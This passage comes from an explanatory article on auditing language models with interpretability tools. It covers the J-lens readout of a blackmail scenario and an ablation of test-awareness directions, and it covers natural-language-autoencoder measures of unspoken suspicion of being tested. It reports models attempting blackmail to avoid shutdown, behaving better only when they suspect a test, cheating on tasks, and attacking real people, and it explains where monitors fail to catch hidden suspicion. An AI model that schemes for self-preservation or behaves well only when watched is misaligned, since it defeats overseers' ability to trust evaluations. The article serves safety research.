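A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes two things: what an activation generally disposes the model to say, and how this particular prompt happens to use it. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "B" if an email is fake. On that prompt, strengthening "fake" makes "B" more likely, so the Jacobian links the two, although almost no other prompt would. The researchers therefore averaged over all positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data:

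J_ℓ = E_{prompt, t, t′ ≥ t} [∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The link between "fake" and "B" mostly disappears in the average, and links that hold across many contexts remain. The result is one matrix per layer. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, which worked slightly better than the last.)

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final steps, which are a rescaling, the vocabulary matrix W_U and the softmax:

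lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Sorting the vocabulary by these scores gives the list of words. Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one word, and researchers add, remove or swap these directions in their interventions.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the final steps directly to the activation. This amounts to assuming that every layer encodes words the way the last one does, which is roughly true of the late layers and less so of earlier ones. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. On some of Gurnee and colleagues' harder prompts, such as recognizing a protein from its sequence,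 the logit lens gave mostly noise until the last layers.

Another alternative, the tuned lens, uses a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's eventual prediction. It predicts the next word best of the three, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps. It is a poor choice for this audit because an auditor can learn very little about how the model interpreted the emails from a good guess at the first word of its reply.

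The J-lens reads an activation using an average of local slopes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects this method to the best possible linear readout. If activations were normally distributed, the average slope would equal the slope of the best linear fit. Real activations aren't exactly normal, and the layers in between aren't linear, so the lens is an approximation.

The J-lens at least takes little compute. Once its matrices exist, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, whereas an NLA has to generate hundreds of tokens. Fitting the J-lens on ten prompts was enough for it to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request, reports in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that his team fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight processors.

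### Why an auditor might expect plans to show up in the lens

Only about 25 word directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this activity the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a small shared store that many brain processes can read. An auditor can leave the theory about brains aside and ask whether the model's deliberate reasoning passes through these directions.

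Some of the internal activity that the lens picks up affects the model's answer. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, and swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time.

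Routine processing seems to work differently. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

If a model has to work out that it could blackmail someone, as it has to work out that the animal is a spider, the lens has a good chance of showing that step. But the lens might show nothing if blackmail came to the model as easily as continuing a Spanish sentence.

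### The readout, email by email

On the blackmail prompt, the lens gave these words:

| What the model was reading | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Early part of the prompt | fake, fictional |
| Emails about the affair | leverage, black (the start of "blackmail"), compromise, scandal |
| End of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| Announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation |
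| Timestamp showing that the shutdown is near | destruction, death, shutdown |
| Last position before the reply | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model identifying an opportunity for blackmail, then taking the shutdown as a threat to its existence, and then considering coercion. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* went further, reporting that the tool reads Claude "plotting blackmail before it types a single character".

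The researchers' version has some support. Nanda found the words about self-preservation and blackmail fairly persuasive and saw no great alternative explanation for them. There is also separate evidence that the J-space can hold the assistant's own reactions to what it reads. In one prompt, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. At that point the lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the finished model, but "pain", "now" and "feels" for the same model before its training as an assistant. "Leverage" could likewise be an assessment of how the affair emails could be used.

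But a security consultant reading the same inbox would also notice that the information gives them leverage, and noticing this is very different from deciding to use it.

### From coercive words to intent

The unaltered model went through six versions of the scenario 30 times each and attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. If all six versions produced readings like the one above, an auditor who raised an alarm at "leverage" and "threatening" would have raised a false alarm in all 180 runs.

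Zero attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each run independently ended in blackmail with probability p, the chance of seeing no attempts would be (1 − p)^180. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/180) ≈ 0.017

Zero attempts in 180 runs is consistent with a blackmail rate of up to about 1.7 percent, or one run in 60. A model that attempted blackmail in 1 percent of such situations would still have about a one-in-six chance of making no attempt in 180 runs.

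Even this bound is probably too tight, because the runs aren't independent. All 30 runs of a prompt use the same emails, so if one detail keeps the model from choosing blackmail, it does so in all 30. A standard correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ measures how alike those runs are. With m = 30 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 180 runs give as much information as about 46 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 6 percent. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate ρ from 180 identical outcomes. More versions of the story would narrow the range better than more runs of these six.

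A reading taken before the reply also cannot show which runs of a prompt will end in blackmail. The model processes a given prompt the same way every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, and chance enters only when the program starts picking tokens for the reply. All 30 runs of a prompt therefore have the same activations up to the first word, even if one ends in blackmail and another in a polite refusal. The reading could at most indicate how likely the model is to blackmail someone after this prompt. An intention to do it in one particular run would have to form while the model writes, and by then an auditor can also read the written reasoning.

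The individual words are also less specific than they look. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a list of words, and when it had read only "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". A concept seems to bring related concepts into the readout. The last readout before the reply includes "assassination" and "murder", but few people would conclude that an email assistant was planning a murder. If those two words appear because they are related to threats, "threatening" could appear for the same reason.

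It is also unclear from a list of words alone who is threatening whom. At the shutdown notice, "threat" presumably refers to the danger to the model. At the last position, "threatening" could refer to what the executive is doing to the model or to what the model could do to the executive.

The readout supports the first of the four claims an auditor might make, that the model encodes the information. To show that the coercive words "leverage" and "blackmail" are part of a plan, researchers would have to ablate only those words in a setting where the model sometimes blackmails people. The paper's main intervention on this scenario created such a setting but removed different words.

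### Removing the suspicion of a test

The lens produced "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, so the model may have behaved well because it took the situation for a test. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues collected the 28 tokens that ranked in the lens's top 20 anywhere in the six prompts and clearly concerned artificiality, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark", "simulation", "mock" and "testing". They ablated the directions for all 28 at every token position, throughout the middle layers where the lens gives meaningful words, and ran each prompt another 30 times.

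| | Unaltered model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Thirteen attempts in 180 runs is 7 percent. If the runs were independent, the ablated model's true rate would probably lie between 4 and 12 percent, and the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated half by luck would be about one in 10,000. Both estimates are weaker because the runs were grouped into six prompts. The result would hold across the different versions of the story if every prompt produced at least one attempt, but it might depend on the wording of a single email if nearly all the attempts came from one prompt.

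In the other 93 percent of runs, the ablated model still didn't attempt blackmail, and it typically reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. The researchers conclude that awareness of the test is one of several causes of the good behavior. Anthropic similarly writes that the behavior "may have been driven in part" by this knowledge.

The paper also says the ablation brings out a tendency that is "otherwise entirely concealed", which goes a little further than the experiment. The 7 percent rate is for a model with 28 directions removed, and the unaltered model might behave differently in an office it believed to be real. Directions such as those for "hypoth" and "fals" could also help the model think through what would happen if it sent a threat, or whether a claim is true, so removing them might make its judgment worse in ways unrelated to tests. The paper reports a comparison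 with the unaltered model, but ablating 28 unrelated words would show whether this kind of damage can lead to blackmail by itself.

An output-based audit would have picked up much of this. In 71 percent of the ordinary runs, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the scenario was a test, often in its opening lines, so anyone reading the transcripts would have known to doubt its good behavior. When the ablated model chose blackmail, it wrote as if the shutdown were real and concluded that blackmail was its only option, so a person or program reading its reasoning could have stopped the email.

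Internal access let the researchers weaken the model's suspicion without changing the emails. An auditor relying on outputs would have to rewrite the emails to make them more convincing, and could never be sure that the rewriting had changed only how real they seemed.

### Did the ablation remove a belief or a word?

Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that the ablation result is as clean as it looks. His "boring hypothesis" is that the ablation simply steers the model away from writing certain words. J-lens directions are defined as those that make particular words more likely. A model also builds on what it has already written, so once it has written that this is clearly a test, the rest of the reply will tend to follow from that. If the ablation blocks that statement, the reply could change even though the model's assessment of the emails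 hasn't. Nanda thinks that deleting these words from the model's output vocabulary might also have substantially reduced stated awareness.

The researchers guarded against this problem elsewhere in the paper. When they ablated the J-space as a whole, they spared any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid interfering with its next output. But in the blackmail experiment, they removed the same 28 directions everywhere.

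On the other hand, their list contains "testing" but not "test", so the ablation did not target the word the model typically used when it called the scenario "clearly a test of my ethics". This is weak evidence, because the directions for the two words probably overlap a good deal.

Nanda also points to evidence against his own hypothesis. In 29 percent of the ordinary runs, about 52, the model never mentioned a test, and none of these ended in blackmail. If only the written statement mattered, these runs should have ended in blackmail about as often as the roughly 175 ablated runs that also lacked one. Assuming that all 13 blackmail attempts were among those 175, the rate there was 7.4 percent. At that rate, we would expect about four attempts in 52 runs, and would see none only about 2 percent of the time. Nanda therefore expects a real effect in the direction the researchers describe,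 mixed with the effect of suppressing words.

The 52 runs in this comparison are not a random sample, and may come mostly from versions of the story that give the model less reason to consider blackmail. And if the ablation did more than block a statement, we can't tell from the comparison whether it removed a suspicion or damaged the model's judgment.

The researchers also intervened on a sparse autoencoder feature that is most active on passages of technical prose, including hoax science papers. The J-lens, applied to the feature's direction, gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". On the blackmail prompt, the feature was most active on the artificial boilerplate of the emails. When the researchers suppressed it, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50.

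This suggests that the model represents fabricated material in general and that its remarks about a test depend on this representation, but it doesn't fully answer Nanda's objection. The feature also promotes the same words, so suppressing it makes the model less likely to say them. The reported effect is also on the model's statements, not on whether it commits blackmail.

His hypothesis also requires that writing "this is a test" changes what a model does next, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that writing such statements into the reasoning of open models had little effect on their behavior, but Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. If Sonnet 4.5 responds as Kimi did, the blocked statement could account for a good part of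 the 13 attempts, but if it responds like the models in the first study, blocking the statement should have changed little and the attempts need another explanation.

The researchers could help to settle this by ablating the 28 directions only while the model reads the emails, not while it writes. The model could then write "test" or "scenario" if it still internally represented the situation as a test. If stated awareness fell anyway and blackmail rose, suppressed vocabulary would no longer be a good explanation.

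### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has trouble with any concept that takes more than one token to name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the auditor has to notice that they belong together. A plan such as "wait until the executive is alone, then mention the photographs" has no single-token name.

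Nanda's work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from China, shows how much the lens's readout depends on the model's vocabulary. Chinese characters fit more meaning into a token, and Qwen has single tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". His team found these tokens in the readout when the model processed ambiguous sentences. Steering against them made Qwen worse at recognizing puns and other wordplay. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations for which the lens has no single token.

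Gurnee and colleagues report that even in the middle layers, the readouts at some positions make no sense to a human reader. They don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognize. In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all readouts are noise.

The opposite problem is having too much to read. The paper reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers, about 14 of which lie in the range where the lens works. A 2,000-token prompt therefore produces about 28,000 lists of words in that range. The researchers selected the positions for the readings in the blackmail case, and anyone who searches thousands of lists for sinister words will probably find some. Nanda expects many false positives. He would use the lens early in an investigation to suggest hypotheses, and other methods to confirm them. Tom McGrath, chief scientist at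 the interpretability company Goodfire, called the lens "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp", according to The Next Web.

For safety, the most serious limit is that a model can use information that never appears in the lens. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal width and asked it to continue. It broke lines at about the right column, so it must have been tracking their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

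The model had the information in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the task required the model to state it or reason with it. A model that had practiced deceiving people as thoroughly as language models practice line breaks might deceive them without any revealing word appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict which computations will pass through the J-space.

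### The lens on other models

Outside researchers have fitted the lens to other models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers ready-made lenses for eight of them. Their availability does not show whether they work as well as Anthropic's.

Nanda's team carried out the most extensive replication, on Qwen 3.6 27B. When they swapped the word the model was thinking of, its report changed in the expected direction, though weakly. They had moderate success getting a concept to appear in the readout by telling the model to think about it. The lens also found intermediate concepts in translation tasks and in text with typos, but the arithmetic and poetry tests failed.

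On two-step factual questions, the swaps changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other, in which case the experiment would not be evidence of intermediate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept. None of Nanda's experiments involved the blackmail scenario.

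*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied the J-lens to Minerva-7B, a smaller model, and compared it with the logit lens. The two methods gave different results in only four cases, and the J-lens did better in all four. If the methods were equally good, one of them would still win all four by chance one time in eight, so this is only a hint. The study also found the J-lens more useful for reading the model's activations than for changing them. Erasing a false idea from the activations made the reply worse in 3 of 25 cases.

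An attempt to apply the J-lens to GPT-2, a much smaller and older family of models, failed. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. Much of that test measured how well each lens predicts the model's next word, which the J-lens also does badly in Sonnet 4.5. But it also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should have suited it better. The logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and models of that size may do too little silent reasoning for the J-lens to detect.

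The outside test most relevant to the blackmail case examined whether the lens can detect a suspicion that the model doesn't state. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and to leave the test out of its written reasoning. They used the symbol to label each run, and scored the model's activations with the J-lens in 22 ways, for example by how strongly the lens favored words about evaluation over words about ordinary use. None of the 22 scores reliably separated the runs with the symbol from those without it.

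Linear probes also failed, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to the J-lens. The researchers fitted the lens to the original model rather than the retrained one, which may have made it less accurate. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because the retrained model may have learned to produce it for exam-style questions without representing anything like "this is a test". But an auditor of a new model wouldn't have even this symbol to check the readings against.

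## Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Auditors who judge a model by its outputs run tests to learn how it will behave in ordinary use. If the model behaves well partly because it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), its good behavior is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

A small calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction s of its runs. It misbehaves at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it doesn't. Overall:

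misbehavior rate = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of an auditor's runs, the auditor sees misbehavior in 0.5 percent of them. If it suspects a test in only 1 percent of ordinary conversations, it misbehaves in almost 5 percent of those, about ten times as often. An auditor who knew in which runs the model suspected a test could look at the rest separately. The chain of thought identifies some of those runs, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

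Bad behavior is harder to dismiss when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in simulated replications the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones during a test could do the same in ordinary use.

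### Counting suspicion that Opus 4.6 did not state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA, which describes activations in sentences, to look for unstated suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. In one transcript, from a version of the blackmail test, the model declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

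To find out how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out its commands to other software. The NLA described the activation at each token, and an automated grader checked each description for signs of evaluation awareness. The researchers counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the grader found signs of it in at least one of the 50 descriptions.

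The grader had to separate descriptions that refer to a test of the model from descriptions of tasks that only look like tests. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as a reference to a test of the model because GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions for AI models, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader's results matched theirs on 97 percent.

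That is good agreement, but even rare errors add up when one description in 50 is enough. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would flag this share of transcripts that contain no sign of awareness:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

The figures for ordinary use are more reassuring than the 97 percent. Anthropic reports that the same procedure flagged fewer than 1 percent of real conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai. By the same formula, a rate that low means that at most about one in 5,000 descriptions was wrongly flagged. The procedure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

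The researchers then looked at 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The NLA measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of them, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. The measure reached 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of programming problems, and 16 percent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The model stated its suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

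The researchers based the 5 percent threshold on the Claude Code transcripts, treating their 4 percent rate as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation that scores 6 percent may therefore be no different from ordinary coding work. The results for destructive coding and SWE-bench Verified are above this range.

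### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers can check a reading of a planned rhyme against the end of the line, but they have no such check for whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should make the model more or less suspicious, and looked at whether the NLA measure rose and fell accordingly. Psychologists validate anxiety questionnaires in much the same way.

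**Evaluation against ordinary use.** A model should suspect a test more often during tests than during real conversations, and the measure was higher on many of the evaluations. But a measure that only detected exam-like formatting would also be higher on them. On SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions sometimes mentioned the benchmark by name. A model that has read about SWE-bench could recognize the format of its problems without representing anything like "someone is testing me now".

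Alignment tests often involve harmful subjects, so the verbalizer might simply write "safety evaluation" whenever an activation encodes something harmful. The researchers ruled this out by including real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or for attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The measure was low on these too.

**Steering.** The researchers took a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matching prompt without that statement. The difference between the activations on the two prompts gave them a direction for evaluation awareness at each layer:

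v = h(prompt that states a test) − h(matching prompt)

They added or subtracted this direction at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the length of a typical activation in the middle of the network. On all six evaluations, the NLA measure rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. The six included exam-question benchmarks on which the model never stated any suspicion.

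This shows that the descriptions depend on the activations and don't just repeat what a reader might guess from the subject of the text. It is weaker evidence of what the model believes without steering. The researchers changed every layer, so they also changed the activation the NLA was reading. A working verbalizer should then report more about testing, even if the change had no effect on the rest of the model.

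They also reanalyzed transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, in which auditors had subtracted the direction at increasing strengths. Six of the nine alignment tests showed almost no awareness of being tested even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced awareness in both the NLA measure and the model's own statements.

**More realistic prompts.** The researchers asked Claude to rewrite the user's messages in eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. One GPQA question gave measurements of an unknown compound and four lettered answers. In the rewritten version, a chemist who has just made the compound says "Hey", gives the same measurements and asks which of the four it is. The researchers left the system prompts unchanged because many contain tool descriptions that the tests need.

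The NLA measure was the same as or lower than on the original prompts in all eleven cases. Several of the differences were small enough to be noise, and on some evaluations the measure was already too low to fall much. It is also hard to separate belief from format in this result, because the rewriting removed the lettered answers along with whatever suspicion they caused.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness. Together, the three results are good evidence that the model encodes something about testing and that the NLA can report it, but weaker evidence that the model has a belief about its own situation. A stricter test could use the same benchmark question in two conversations, first as a student's pasted homework and then as a test of the model's ability. A measure of suspicion should be higher in the second conversation, whereas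 a measure of the question's format would be the same in both.

### When the model states more than the NLA finds

On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model stated its suspicion. It should have been at least as high, because a model that writes "this looks like a test" presumably also represents that thought internally.

The likely cause is the sampling of tokens. A response in this test runs to several thousand tokens, and a remark about a test takes up only a few of them. Suppose the remark is 30 tokens long in a response of 3,000. The chance that 50 random tokens all miss it is

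(1 − 30/3000)^50 ≈ 0.6

So if the suspicion were readable only at the remark itself, the procedure would overlook it in about 60 percent of such transcripts.

But sampling more tokens might not help, because the researchers found that the NLA's descriptions gave no sign of awareness even at tokens right next to the remark. Perhaps the model represents the suspicion only briefly. The NLA might also leave it out, because training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and a background suspicion may contribute little to an activation that mostly concerns the next few words of an email. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the question to future work. Until someone answers it, an auditor can't take a low NLA reading as evidence that a model thought a scenario was real.

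The blackmail result is one reason the researchers describe their measure as relative. It can show that a model is more suspicious in one condition than in another, but it isn't calibrated. The 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that the model thought there was a 26 percent chance it was being tested, or that it suspected nothing on the other 74 percent of problems.

The number also depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. Suppose each token in a set of transcripts has a 0.5 percent chance of giving a description that counts as aware, independently of the others. For the same model, the procedure would then flag 5 percent of the transcripts with 10 tokens each, 22 percent with 50, and 92 percent with 500.

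Even relative comparisons need care, because fifty tokens may cover most of a short exam answer but only a small part of a long agent session. Comparing two versions of the same evaluation is therefore safer than ranking SWE-bench Verified against the blackmail test.

### How far to trust an NLA's description

An NLA also makes things up, as it did with the white jacket in the couplet. To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text similar to a model's training data, including a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the claims that someone could check against the text and judged whether each was true. (The judge made some mistakes of its own.)

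Claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about its details. For the Korean passage, the NLA correctly identified the subject as historical records, but it also named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Most false claims, including this one, were related to the passage's subject.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

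They also tried using the reconstructor, the half of the NLA that turns a description back into an activation, to check whether the claims in a description were true. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

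Training improved the reconstructions but didn't reduce confabulation. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat, even though true claims help the reconstruction more. The writing also got worse.

All of these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claim that a model suspects a test is about the model's thinking, and there is nothing to check it against. The researchers use the same rules of thumb for both kinds of claim, but it is unclear how well the rules work for claims about thinking. For example, repetition could be misleading because the same verbalizer describes neighboring activations that have a lot in common, and it could produce the same unfounded claim at ten tokens in a row.

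The awareness count doesn't follow the rule about repetition, because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. The low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that stray claims about testing are rare there, but they could be more common on evaluations, where the activations contain more information that a capable verbalizer might associate with a test.

### Asking, probing and the J-lens

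The easiest alternative is to ask the model afterward whether the transcript came from an evaluation. As with any follow-up question, the model may work out the answer only when asked, or may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to the first problem because it receives a single activation, not the whole conversation, though it can still make some inferences of its own.

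The AISI investigation shows another difficulty with asking the model. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. We can't tell from its answer whether it was working from a different assumption during the attack or knew about the harm and went ahead.

Linear probes don't rely on the model's self-report, and they take so little compute that an auditor could run them on every token instead of a sample. But researchers can only label the training texts as tests or ordinary use, not by what the model believed, so the probe will learn whatever separates the two sets, which may be formatting. An NLA has some advantage here because nobody trains or prompts it to look for tests. When its output mentions one anyway, that is better evidence than a positive result from a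 tool built only to detect this suspicion.

The J-lens can pick up signs of suspicion earlier than the NLA study did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read only tokens from the model's responses, while the lens gave "fake" when Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the blackmail prompt. But "fake" could also describe something in the office inbox, such as an invoice. To measure awareness from such words, an auditor would need to know how often the lens gives them on ordinary email.

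In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, the lens and linear probes also failed to detect unstated awareness reliably. But the earlier ablation of test-related words in Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence that the representations affect what the model does, which the NLA count does not.

### Awareness in models released since Opus 4.6

Developers now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model said it suspected it was being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. The model's internal representations also seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use.

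Other recent figures come from several different measures:

| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which internal readings show the model considering that it may be in a test | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Transcripts in which internal readings connect awareness to a choice the model makes | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
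| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the figure for Mythos Preview. It also includes an example of how stated awareness can mislead. Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more remarks about being in a test than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model words them, and less to a change in how it reasons about tests.

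The next four figures come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. The percentages count scores of 6 or higher, which require the readings to connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

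This standard is stricter than the one in the Opus 4.6 study, because it requires the model to have used the information as well as encoded it. But a judge who sees a connection in the readings could be wrong. Suppressing the awareness and checking whether the choice changed would be a stronger test.

The 96 percent comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026). It is so much higher than the 43 percent partly because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

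If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, setting those runs aside would make its behavior hard to study, because only about 40 runs in every 1,000 would remain. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehavior in runs without suspicion could still be as high as 7 percent. If all 1,000 runs could be used and the model behaved well in every one, the upper limit would be 0.3 percent.

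*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can recognize tests, as Claude models can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Does the suspicion change what the model does?

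A model could recognize every test and still behave the same way everywhere. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its written principles. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but it should act as if the consequences could be real. If it does, high awareness of being tested would do little harm to an audit. cheema therefore objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card contains little about whether awareness makes the model's behavior better or worse, and by how much.

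The evidence on this varies between models. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behavior by June. In November, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks where they encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations, so an audit based on these tests would have made them look less safe than they were.

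Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing its purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

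If this holds more widely, a yes-or-no measure of awareness leaves out much of what an auditor needs, including what the model thinks the test is for. A probe can't identify this unless someone has labeled examples of each possible purpose, but an NLA might, because its output is in sentences.

Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, may react more strongly than Fable 5.1 to being told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that invites cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the environment "is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". With the line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, and Fable 5.1 in 53 percent instead of 57 percent.

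These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a regular programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws but that nobody had designed as a trap. This fits the idea that the model behaves better when it recognizes a trap, though one such task is weak evidence.

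In their work on the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Transcripts of good behavior fit both explanations. To help distinguish them, researchers could weaken the newer models' internal representations of testing and rerun the scenario, using an unrelated change of similar size as a control.

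## Lie detectors built on internal activity

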